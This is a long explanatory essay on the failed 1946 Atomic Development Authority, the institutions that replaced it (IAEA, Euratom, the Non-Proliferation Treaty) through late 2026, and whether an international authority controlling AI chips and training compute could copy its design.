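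In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected a proposal to tell the world about the atomic bomb project with a view to international control. Churchill enclosed a copy of their agreement in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. A fuller text, Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), shows that they also ordered enquiries into Niels Bohr's activities. Churchill thought that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for talking to Soviet citizens about atomic matters.

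Bohr's proposal would have revealed less than Roosevelt and Churchill feared, because Soviet spies had been reporting on the British project since 1941. It also came a year before Stalin's August 1945 order to accelerate the Soviet bomb project, so that order is not evidence that the proposal would have failed. But Stalin had already expanded his own smaller project in 1943, and Bohr did not say how countries would inspect one another or what they would do with their mines and plants. An early conversation might have reduced Soviet suspicion, but it is much harder to see how it would have led to anything like the ADA.

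Stimson had once wanted the Soviet Union to grant its citizens more freedom before the United States shared atomic information. By 11 September 1945 he had decided that this demand would only cause resentment. In a memorandum that month, he told Truman that the way to make a man trustworthy "is to trust him", and warned that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would make the Soviets more suspicious.

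Stimson proposed that the United States, after consulting Britain, approach Moscow directly. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would also impound its existing bombs, provided that none of the three used an atomic bomb without the others' consent. They could share the commercial benefits of atomic energy, bring in France and China later, and finally make the agreement part of the United Nations system. Stimson advised against starting with a conference of many nations because he thought the Soviets would not take it seriously.

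After a cabinet discussion on 21 September, Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy and successor, said in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that he thoroughly agreed with Stimson's idea. Others at the meeting mistakenly thought Stimson wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Truman and Byrnes later chose Bush's United Nations route, which OSTI says appealed to Byrnes because it delayed substantive direct talks with the Soviets.

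Stimson's offer would have avoided two of the later quarrels, because it did not require the Soviet Union to hand over its mines or to join a body where it would usually lose the vote. But the memorandum contained no system of inspection. Stalin had started his crash programme three weeks earlier and could have continued it in secret, and American intelligence was too poor to detect this reliably. In the terms of the toy case, t would have been close to zero. Stimson acknowledged that he might be gambling on Soviet good faith. The approach was worth trying because the United States had so few bombs to impound that it would have given up little at first, but even if the approach had succeeded, the most likely result was a promise that did not last long.

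If the United States had presented the original Acheson–Lilienthal Report in 1946, without Baruch's changes, it would have avoided the long argument about the veto. The report might also have been easier to amend, because the consultants had left penalties and timing open. But the original plan had the same early survey and late disarmament, as well as international ownership, and Moscow kept rejecting these terms after the veto dispute had narrowed. Truman would also have had more trouble with the Senate, where Baruch's reputation was one of the plan's few advantages.

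### How much would have had to change?

The three cases give different kinds of support to the claim that failure was overdetermined. Changing the delegate or the wording in 1946 would probably have achieved nothing. A direct offer in 1945 might have produced a weaker agreement. Historians have too little evidence to say whether a different choice in 1944 would have changed the outcome.

Either Soviet or American resistance could probably have prevented the ADA by itself. Stalin would not have admitted foreign inspectors even if the American government had been more generous. If he had been more open, the plan would still have faced an American military that relied on the bomb to defend Europe and a Senate that feared losing it. The spy scandal and Baruch's personality made agreement less likely, but the ADA could have failed without them.

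Craig and Radchenko reach a similar verdict for a simpler reason. They argue that once the bomb existed, partial cooperation would protect no one, and that "no two nations in history were less prepared" for total cooperation. Bischof notes that they blame both governments and give ideology little importance. Their argument is strongest against plans to abolish the bomb, and less persuasive against a modest first step such as a halt to production, which neither side tried.

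Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances could have produced international control. Their examples include two powers with equal armies and arsenals, fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia, leaders who worried much more about a long arms race, and a Soviet Union willing to accept second place. They also list a successful American attack on the Soviet programme, although that would have been conquest or coercion rather than the negotiated system the consultants had in mind.

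Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945 is a much less remote possibility than the others. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States if he had died then. Stalin was 66 and largely decided atomic policy himself. If his death could have changed Soviet policy, the outcome depended more on one person than the word "overdetermined" implies. An agreement would still have required his successors to let foreigners into Beria's factories and Truman to persuade the Senate to give up the bombs.

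## What was set up in place of the Atomic Development Authority?

Governments divided part of the ADA's work among two organisations and a treaty and dropped the rest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes atomic energy and inspects national plants but does not own them. Euratom, a European body that began work in 1958, legally owns its members' civil plutonium and enriched uranium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made inspection compulsory for almost every country without atomic weapons, and let five countries keep theirs.

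| The ADA's task | Who does it now | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Owning or leasing uranium mines | Nobody | States and firms own them |
| Running enrichment plants and plutonium reactors | Nobody | States and firms run them; the IAEA inspects many |
| Owning bomb material | Euratom, in its member states | Legal title only, and not for military material |
| Supplying reactor fuel | The IAEA, since 2019 | One emergency reserve |
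| Inspection | The IAEA and Euratom | Mostly of plants that governments declare |
| Ending national atomic arsenals | Nobody | Five states promised to negotiate |

### Atoms for Peace

Americans lost interest in international control after the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), once the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, officials in Washington worried instead about when the Soviets would have enough bombs to knock out the United States.

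President Dwight Eisenhower returned to the subject at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. In his speech, *Atoms for Peace*, he proposed that governments contribute uranium and fissionable material from their own stockpiles to an international agency (Eisenhower, 1953). The agency would guard this "bank" of material and allocate it for electricity, medicine and agriculture.

The ADA would have been the only lawful producer of bomb material, whereas Eisenhower's agency would have held only what governments chose to give it. He expected the first contributions to be small. He said the plan's great advantage was that countries could begin without agreeing on worldwide inspection. It also avoided the 1946 quarrel over who should disarm first, because it required nobody to disarm. Eisenhower hoped the contributions would begin to reduce the destructive power of the stockpiles, but he also told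 the delegates that the American stockpile was growing every day.

Some officials soon worried about Atoms for Peace. In October 1955 Baruch complained to the secretary of state that the government seemed to have stopped thinking about control. Farley (1955), in a State Department memorandum titled *Control of Peacetime Uses of Atomic Energy*, then summarised a draft paper by Harold Knapp of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Knapp thought the programme's main threat to security was the spread of power reactors and plutonium separation, rather than the material the United States might give away. The National Security Archive (2019) later headlined the story *"Atoms for Peace" Was Actually a "Threat to Peace"*, which is slightly stronger than Knapp's wording.

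Knapp estimated that any fairly advanced industrial country could build a suitable reactor for $10 million to $15 million. For another half a million, it could build a plant to separate about 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. He could find the instructions in published literature. He named the Netherlands, Israel and Argentina as examples of countries that might do this.

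Israel built atomic weapons using a reactor from France. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The reactor's heavy water came from the United States. The Netherlands and Argentina never built a bomb. Knapp was right about how countries could get a bomb, but he could not tell from a country's ability to build one whether it would.

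### An agency that inspects by agreement

The IAEA's founding statute gave the agency more of the powers proposed for the ADA than it ever used. The statute allows the IAEA to acquire its own plants and store fissionable material. The agency must spread any such stocks so that no country or region holds too much, similar to how the five consultants had wanted to balance the ADA's plants. It can also require a country to deposit surplus plutonium with it.

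But the IAEA has these powers over a country's material only in projects it assists, or where governments ask it to apply safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting and inspection that should reveal any diversion of material to weapons. Most countries bought reactors and fuel directly from the United States, the Soviet Union or other suppliers, so the bank never became important. The IAEA has never collected surplus plutonium either.

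Where safeguards apply, the statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material. If they find a violation, the IAEA's Board of Governors can cut off assistance and ask for supplied material back. It must also report the violation to the Security Council. The Board decides by majority vote, so no great power can block a finding that a country has cheated. But any of the five permanent members can veto the Security Council's response, which is the arrangement Baruch had tried to prevent.

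### What Euratom's ownership means

Euratom came closer to the ADA in law. Its six founding members, Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, signed the treaty in March 1957. The treaty makes the Community the owner of all "special fissile materials" (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) under its safeguards.

The members had different reasons for agreeing to this. CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials* explains that France wanted cheap fuel for its own plants and wanted to stop West Germany from developing an independent atomic industry. West Germany resisted until February 1957, when the six governments limited the ownership rule to special fissile materials. The rule therefore left out natural uranium, although the consultants of 1946 had wanted control to start with the ore. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a European Commission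 lawyer, writes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that the United States would export material to Europe only if it could be sure the material would be used for civilian purposes.

A power company that holds enriched uranium has an unlimited right to use and consume it. Euratom records the material's value in a special account, where it credits itself and debits the company. If the price changes, the company bears the loss or keeps the gain. Euratom's ownership is thus mostly an accounting entry. When Britain left Euratom's system at the end of 2020, title to such material in Britain passed to whoever had the right to use it, and the uranium could stay where it was.

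Other Euratom powers have more practical effect. The Euratom Supply Agency has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, although companies usually negotiate the terms themselves. The European Commission runs its own inspections under authority that member states have transferred to it. It can also punish companies directly, with penalties under the treaty that range from a warning to the withdrawal of material. The Commission and the government concerned can also put a company under outside management for up to four months.

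None of this stopped France from building a bomb, which it first tested in 1960. The treaty's *Provisions for the encouragement of progress in the field of nuclear energy* exempt material that a state is processing for defence or keeping in a military establishment, so the Community doesn't own that material either. Fouquet (2019) concludes in *Nuclear Policy in the EU from a Legal and Institutional Point-of-View* that inspectors could verify that French material was for military use but could not prevent that use. Euratom shows that governments will accept international ownership when they keep possession of the material and their weapons are exempt, the two things the ADA was meant to change.

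### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the memorandum on Knapp's paper, Farley noted that the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in keeping atomic weapons from other countries. In 1946 each had wanted the other to give something up, but by the 1960s they could agree on a treaty under which other countries gave up the most.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire atomic weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they have a right to peaceful atomic energy, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for this, and nobody inspects the five countries' weapons. Any party can leave on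 three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

IAEA inspectors work much like auditors. They compare a plant's records with what they can measure, using a simple balance:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plutonium plant starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 800 and ships 790. It should have 110 left. If inspectors find 104, 6 are unaccounted for. But if the plant can measure its yearly intake only to within 1 per cent, an error of 8 kilograms is normal, and inspectors cannot tell from the balance alone whether anyone stole the 6. Eight kilograms is also what the IAEA calls a "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly what a country needs for a first bomb. A plant ten times larger would have an uncertainty of ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals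 and samples.

Under the standard agreements of the 1970s, these routine visits covered only agreed points in plants that the government had declared. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed the government's consent.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq was a party to the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to search the whole country. They found that Iraq had been secretly building plants to enrich uranium with electromagnets, a method the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge. Some of the work had been done at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no right to enter before the war.

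This discovery counts against both sides of the 1946 argument. Inspection of declared plants had failed, as the consultants predicted. But they had also believed that a secret programme would be too large to hide, and Iraq had hidden one that used a method from their own time. International ownership would not have exposed it, because Iraq was already breaking the rules and nobody had noticed. Inspectors needed the right to search undeclared sites, which they lacked and the ADA would have lacked too.

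The IAEA then began to look for undeclared nuclear work. Its inspectors started taking dust samples, which can reveal traces of enrichment. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which a country also reports on its uranium mines, nuclear research and production of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit such places at 24 hours' notice, and sometimes at two hours' when they are already on a site. About 140 states now apply the protocol.

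In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but IAEA samples showed that it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked for a special inspection in February 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. An agreement with the United States froze its plutonium programme from 1994, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and withdrew from the treaty the next month. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The European Leadership Network (2026) points out that no other country has tested one this century.

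The ADA's designers had counted on about a year's warning. After North Korea expelled inspectors, other countries had almost four years before its nuclear test. They tried sanctions and talks, and neither worked. A war could have killed huge numbers of people in South Korea. The ADA would have faced the same choice if North Korea had seized one of its plants. This supports Baruch's view that a warning was not enough, but it does not show that his penalties would have worked.

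### The fuel bank

In 2019 the IAEA revived the idea of an international fuel supply on a small scale, when it filled a fuel bank at Oskemen in Kazakhstan. The bank holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to refuel one large power reactor for about three years. The IAEA owns the uranium and can sell it to a country that has lost its normal supply for political reasons and is complying with IAEA safeguards. Donors paid for the bank, including the American investor Warren Buffett, who gave 50 million dollars.

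The bank is meant to give countries one less reason to build their own enrichment plants, but it does not forbid such plants, whereas the ADA would have. By the method used above for denatured fuel, 90 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4.95 per cent could yield about 4,300 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium, or some 170 lots of 25 kilograms. The bank's location is still safer than those in the consultants' plan, because Kazakhstan has no plant to enrich the uranium further, while the countries hosting the ADA's plants would have had one.

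### Was inspection without ownership bound to fail?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. Five are the nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Of the other four, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and later left. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined in 1991. No country that promised in the treaty not to acquire atomic weapons has tested one before announcing its withdrawal.

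This is a far better result than the consultants expected from inspection. The inspectors who uncovered North Korea's false declaration were also better than the second-rate policemen the consultants had imagined. But nobody can credit the whole result to inspection. Many countries had American or Soviet protection, or decided that a bomb would cost too much. Countries that did not want a bomb also had the least reason to refuse inspectors. And the count would not include any secret programme that inspectors have missed.

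The IAEA's job has also been easier than policing a world without atomic bombs, because the institutions that replaced the ADA left the largest arsenals alone. The number of nuclear weapons in the world grew to about 70,000 by the mid-1980s and is still about 12,000. This was a failure to achieve the ADA's main purpose rather than a failure of inspection, since the nuclear powers never agreed to inspections that covered their whole arsenals.

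Iran is the best evidence for the consultants' view. The treaty does not forbid a country to enrich uranium, even close to weapons grade, as long as it declares the work. Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent while inspectors measured it. Under the ADA, the enrichment plant itself would have been a violation.

### The regime in late 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA the following month. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2026), an arrangement signed in Cairo briefly restored cooperation. Iran stopped implementing the arrangement after Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of United Nations sanctions. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that it brought further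 strikes on nuclear sites.

By November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. In the previous quarter they had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Nobody outside Iran could say what had happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent just before the strikes, which contains enough uranium-235 for ten significant quantities. Iran has also declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but has never let inspectors in, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026). The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (*IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment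 plant*, The National, 2026).

Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming his country for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iran's state-run Press TV. Iran has its own reasons to hide the uranium, but its fear of further attacks also clearly illustrates the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, since inspectors who locate the material for the IAEA might also help someone bomb it.

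The dispute spread to the treaty's review conference, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. Anonymous diplomats told Arms Control Today, for *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, that the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its plants. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament. The last draft had already lost its references to North Korea, to a halt to producing bomb material and to a successor for New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons until it expired in February.

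*The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that this was the third review conference in a row to fail, which had never happened before. The loss of access in Iran is more serious, because the conference's failure did not cancel any inspections. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that the treaty's obligations still apply. In the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), she also warns the nuclear powers that if they do not disarm, they should not assume other countries will keep their side of the bargain. The next review conference is due in 2031.

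## Could an AI authority copy the design of the Atomic Development Authority?

An AI authority could copy the ADA's central idea, which was to control a scarce physical input that every dangerous project needs. For AI, that input is advanced computer chips. Other parts of the 1946 design transfer badly, mainly because people can copy a finished AI model and developers need less computing each year to make an equally capable one.

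Developers create a model by training it, using chips to run an enormous number of calculations that gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Running the finished model is called inference. Engineers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, and call the hardware and processing time "compute".

### Four proposals

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketched four possible bodies: a scientific commission, a joint safety research project, a standards organisation and a "Frontier AI Collaborative". It listed the ADA and the IAEA's fuel bank among the precedents for the Collaborative. The fuel bank is the closer match, because the Collaborative would mainly give poorer countries access to advanced AI and would not need a monopoly.

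Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) revived the 1946 concept in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. Under their "International Monopoly", a single international body would control the most advanced AI, and nobody could build such a system without it. They thought it too soon to say whether this would work better than the alternatives, but considered a version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty the most feasible option.

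Two later proposals aim to delay superintelligence, AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that could halt progress towards superintelligence for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as one example of such an agreement.

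AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and companies in many countries then develop AI slowly and openly. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to the group's announcement, *AI 2040*, it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

| Part of the design | ADA, 1946 | International Monopoly, 2024 | MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Plan A, 2026 |
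|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled input | Uranium and thorium | Advanced chips, perhaps also training methods | AI chips and some research | AI chips |
| Who owns the plants or data centres | The ADA | One international body | Their present owners, under inspection | Many companies, under monitoring |
| Where they are | Spread among the major powers | Possibly somewhere easy to attack | Large ones stay put; small ones may have to merge | In several countries, exposed to destruction by rivals |
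| Research | The ADA's own, including on weapons | The body's own, perhaps partly secret | Banned or monitored if it advances general AI | All public |

### Uranium and chips

Every route to a bomb started with uranium, so the consultants wanted the ADA to control the ore first. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives similar reasons for starting with chips. The compute used to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and large groups of chips are in buildings that outsiders can find. Algorithms and data are much harder to police because people can copy and share them.

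In some ways chips are easier to control than ore. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. An authority would not have to keep searching the world for new deposits. Most AI chips also stay in use for only a few years, so whoever controls the factories eventually controls most of the chips in use. But unlike a uranium deposit, a chip industry is something a government can build, and China already makes some notable AI chips of its own.

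Finding the existing chips would be harder. Scher and colleagues give governments 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, and move it to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Governments would search sales records, measure electricity use, question technicians and reward whistleblowers with asylum.

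Plan A would track 98.5 per cent of chips at audited "whitesites", according to a news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The number of missing chips matters more than the percentage. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, the untracked 1.5 per cent would equal 150,000 H100s, enough for a very large secret project.

### Where does dangerous work begin?

The consultants called an activity safe if it was physically unable to contribute to a bomb. Nobody can yet apply such a test to AI, because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities, but they use the amount of training as a substitute:

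- **Below 10²² FLOP**, anyone may train a model without permission.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP**, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the training in writing. Developers may use only techniques on an approved list.
- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP**, the treaty bans training, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- **For models that already exist**, the treaty bans further training above 10²³ FLOP.

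These limits are strict, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) sets a threshold a hundred times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, but would only require developers who cross it to report the training and let independent evaluators test the model.

The separate limit for existing models addresses a problem that denatured fuel also had. Reactor fuel leaves the plant with most of the enrichment for a bomb already done. Similarly, someone who wants to make a published model more dangerous can build on all its earlier training. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall published weights and try only to prevent large modifications.

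Remote access is a better counterpart to leasing denatured fuel. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send questions and receive answers. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest using remote access to share the benefits of AI with countries that lack the technology. It is safer than leasing fuel in one respect, because the developer can cut off a customer immediately. But the customer depends on the developer, much as a country without its own enrichment plant would have depended on the ADA.

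### Ownership or inspection?

The consultants chose international ownership because inspectors would struggle to judge the purpose of work in a national plant. The International Monopoly follows the same reasoning. If states had no large training clusters, nobody would need to examine what each state was training, although someone would still have to track chips to find secret clusters.

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, private owners would keep their chips. Some would have to move small clusters into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. Their governments would have to update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before any chips moved.

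Under the treaty, a cluster of 17 H100s outside a declared facility would be a violation in itself, like an unauthorised mine under the ADA. The treaty thus keeps the ADA's most useful legal feature without transferring ownership.

Inside a declared facility, inspectors would still have to judge what the chips are doing, because the same chips can run an old chatbot or train a new model. The treaty allows cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work to check that the results match. It also allows limits on the speed of connections between chips, because 2025 training methods needed much faster connections than inference. If inspectors still cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.

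An international owner would avoid some of this work but would concentrate power. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a group of states might take control of the monopoly and exclude everyone else. They suggest that the monopoly might be unable to dominate the world because it would have no military forces, just as an atomic research agency would have had no way to deliver a bomb. This is less reassuring for AI, because cyberattacks can be carried out without aircraft or other military delivery systems.

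One way to reduce the danger would be to require digital "keys" from several major powers before a large training run could start, much as two people must authorise a nuclear launch. The written approvals in Scher and colleagues' treaty are a low-tech version of this. They also give Washington and Beijing a veto over training in every member country.

### Data centres as hostages

The ADA would have spread its plants among the major powers so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, its rivals could seize those on theirs. Newer proposals rely more on the threat of destruction. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest building the monopoly's data centres where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. Taiwan's chip factories are already in a somewhat similar position.

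In Plan A, countries deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction". The draft treaty is less explicit, but it gathers chips into fewer places partly so that others can disable them if a government breaks the agreement. Inspectors should be able to reach each site from an international airport within about 12 hours.

Destroying a data centre would stop a training run, but if the operators had already copied the model's weights elsewhere, they could resume it on other chips. The threat of a strike therefore works only if other countries know where most of the remaining chips are. It also makes each government worry that a rival will strike first on a false alarm. That danger would have been smaller under the consultants' plan for matching seizures.

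### Secret, banned or public research

The ADA was supposed to do its own research, including on weapons, so that its engineers would not fall behind a cheating government. Scher and colleagues instead want to stop research that would make general AI more capable, allow it to be trained with fewer chips, improve the chips themselves or help people evade monitoring. An international technical body would classify such work as banned or allowed under supervision. It would also improve verification methods and test models from the supervised middle range to see how quickly the field was advancing.

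Enforcing this would mean monitoring people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people may be critical to the most advanced work. Officials could interview them and check where they work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. A small team working on an unfamiliar approach with ordinary computers could be almost impossible to find.

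Plan A makes all AI research public, which is closer to Niels Bohr's hope for open science than to the ADA. Inspectors could learn new methods at the same time as everyone else, but so could the staff of a secret project, who would need fewer chips to use them. Public research therefore makes sense only if countries are confident that hidden clusters are small, whereas a research ban tries to keep small clusters from becoming dangerous.

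### How long would a breakout take?

The consultants counted on about a year between the seizure of an ADA plant and a useful number of bombs. A government that seized a data centre would have working chips on the first day. The minimum training time follows from a simple formula:

Training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip)

Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at half their maximum speed in a low-precision format, which gives about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for an H100. The table applies this rate to larger clusters and includes Scher and colleagues' estimates of how easily others could find the clusters.

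| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Could others find the cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | With difficulty |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Yes |

Real projects would take longer, because large clusters lose efficiency and developers need time for experiments and failed attempts. Nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would require. But the figures show why an AI authority could not count on the ADA's year of warning. The clusters that are easiest to find also train models fastest, so inspectors might notice a breakout at once and still have only days to stop it.

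The draft treaty sets short deadlines and a series of steps:

1. A country that suspects a violation asks for an explanation. The accused government must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and explain within five days.
2. The United States and China can jointly order an inspection, and the accused government must open the site within 24 hours.
3. If they agree that someone broke the rules, they can demand closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips, or call for sanctions.
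4. Any member with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence may take "Protective Actions" as a last resort. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes.

Members would normally try trade restrictions, visa bans or the UN Security Council before attacking, but could skip these in an emergency. An attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat ended. The other members would agree in advance not to treat a justified attack as aggression. This goes well beyond the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which specified no penalties. It also lets a single government decide when to attack, with a review only afterwards.

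Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would provide much more warning. Scher and colleagues estimate that a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. The treaty would limit chip production if a growing stock made breakout too easy.

### Is AI too different from atomic energy?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, depends heavily on private companies and changes quickly. Hatz replies that such differences can make the comparison more useful, because they help show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

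Model weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied, and this difference does the most damage to an ADA-style design. One copy can become thousands, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Controlling chips can therefore prevent people from creating a dangerous model, but it offers much weaker protection once someone has stolen or published the weights.

For this reason Scher and colleagues want to stop training before dangerous models exist. They wrote in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of greatly advancing AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That assumption was much weaker by late 2026, when AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research. Inspectors would also have to monitor what existing models were doing, which is more intrusive than inspecting training and may not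 be reliable.

Better algorithms cause the same problem, more slowly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. After three years of such progress, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 27 days. Improvement can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of compute by itself. An authority could lower its thresholds, but eventually it would have to monitor ordinary computers.

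Atomic energy had a similar problem, because gas centrifuges made enrichment plants much smaller and easier to hide. But the minimum amount of uranium needed for a bomb did not fall threefold every year. According to the news summary of Plan A, compute will become too hard to track in about ten years, so Plan A treats chip control as a way to gain time.

The other two objections have better answers. Limits on all computing would be unacceptable, but AI chips differ visibly from phone chips, partly because they have much more fast memory. AI is already useful to far more people than atomic energy was in 1946, but the treaty lets people keep using existing AI services. Users and companies would still lose a lot, because they would go without whatever better models could have offered.

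Private companies now lead AI development, whereas the American government controlled Oak Ridge and Hanford in 1946. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University tracked in 2022. Taking over companies' data centres would require compensation and provoke strong opposition. But a government can inspect or fine a company more easily than it can a foreign military. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore see an opportunity for cooperation, although they expect governments to take a larger role as AI becomes more powerful.

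### Can anyone verify it?

Some checks need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Chips that report their own location or use would reduce the need for visits, but current ones are not secure enough. Scher and colleagues expect good versions to take two to five years to develop, though less secure ones could be ready sooner. The summary of Plan A allows one to two years to build its verification system.

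*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that AI verification "may be workable". It also discusses the trade-off between transparency and security, and the difficulty of proving that something is not happening. Inspectors can show much more easily that a declared data centre follows the rules than that no secret one exists. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects, as well as disagreements within the team behind the scenario.

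All this evidence comes from engineering studies and estimates rather than from an inspection system operating between rivals. It makes it plausible that an authority could control very large training runs, but gives much less reason to think it could control small clusters, stolen models and new algorithms, which would matter more each year.

### Is aviation the closer precedent?

As an industry, aviation resembles AI more closely than atomic energy does. Airliners were commercial, popular, often privately run and could be converted to military use. A data centre is even easier to convert, because its owner can switch it from running a customer service chatbot to military work without rebuilding anything.

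A compute threshold resembles William McDougall's speed limit for commercial aircraft, because both allow civilian use below a technical limit. But a slow airliner could still drop bombs, and a model below the threshold may likewise be dangerous if its designers find a better algorithm.

Aviation also produced a working institution, ICAO, and the United States reinforces common safety standards by barring airlines that do not meet them. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed a similar system for AI, in which an international body would certify countries that regulate civilian AI properly. Other states could refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries or to sell them specialised chips. Such a system could start without a world monopoly, and companies would have a commercial reason to support it.

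But ICAO sets rules for civil aviation and does not limit air forces. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that civilian standards could protect privacy and make commercial AI safer, but would not stop a military race. An airliner is also large, visible and impossible to copy, and no single converted airliner could have decided a war. A secret AI project would be more like a hidden bomb if it could give its owner a lasting advantage, because other countries might never get a chance to retaliate.

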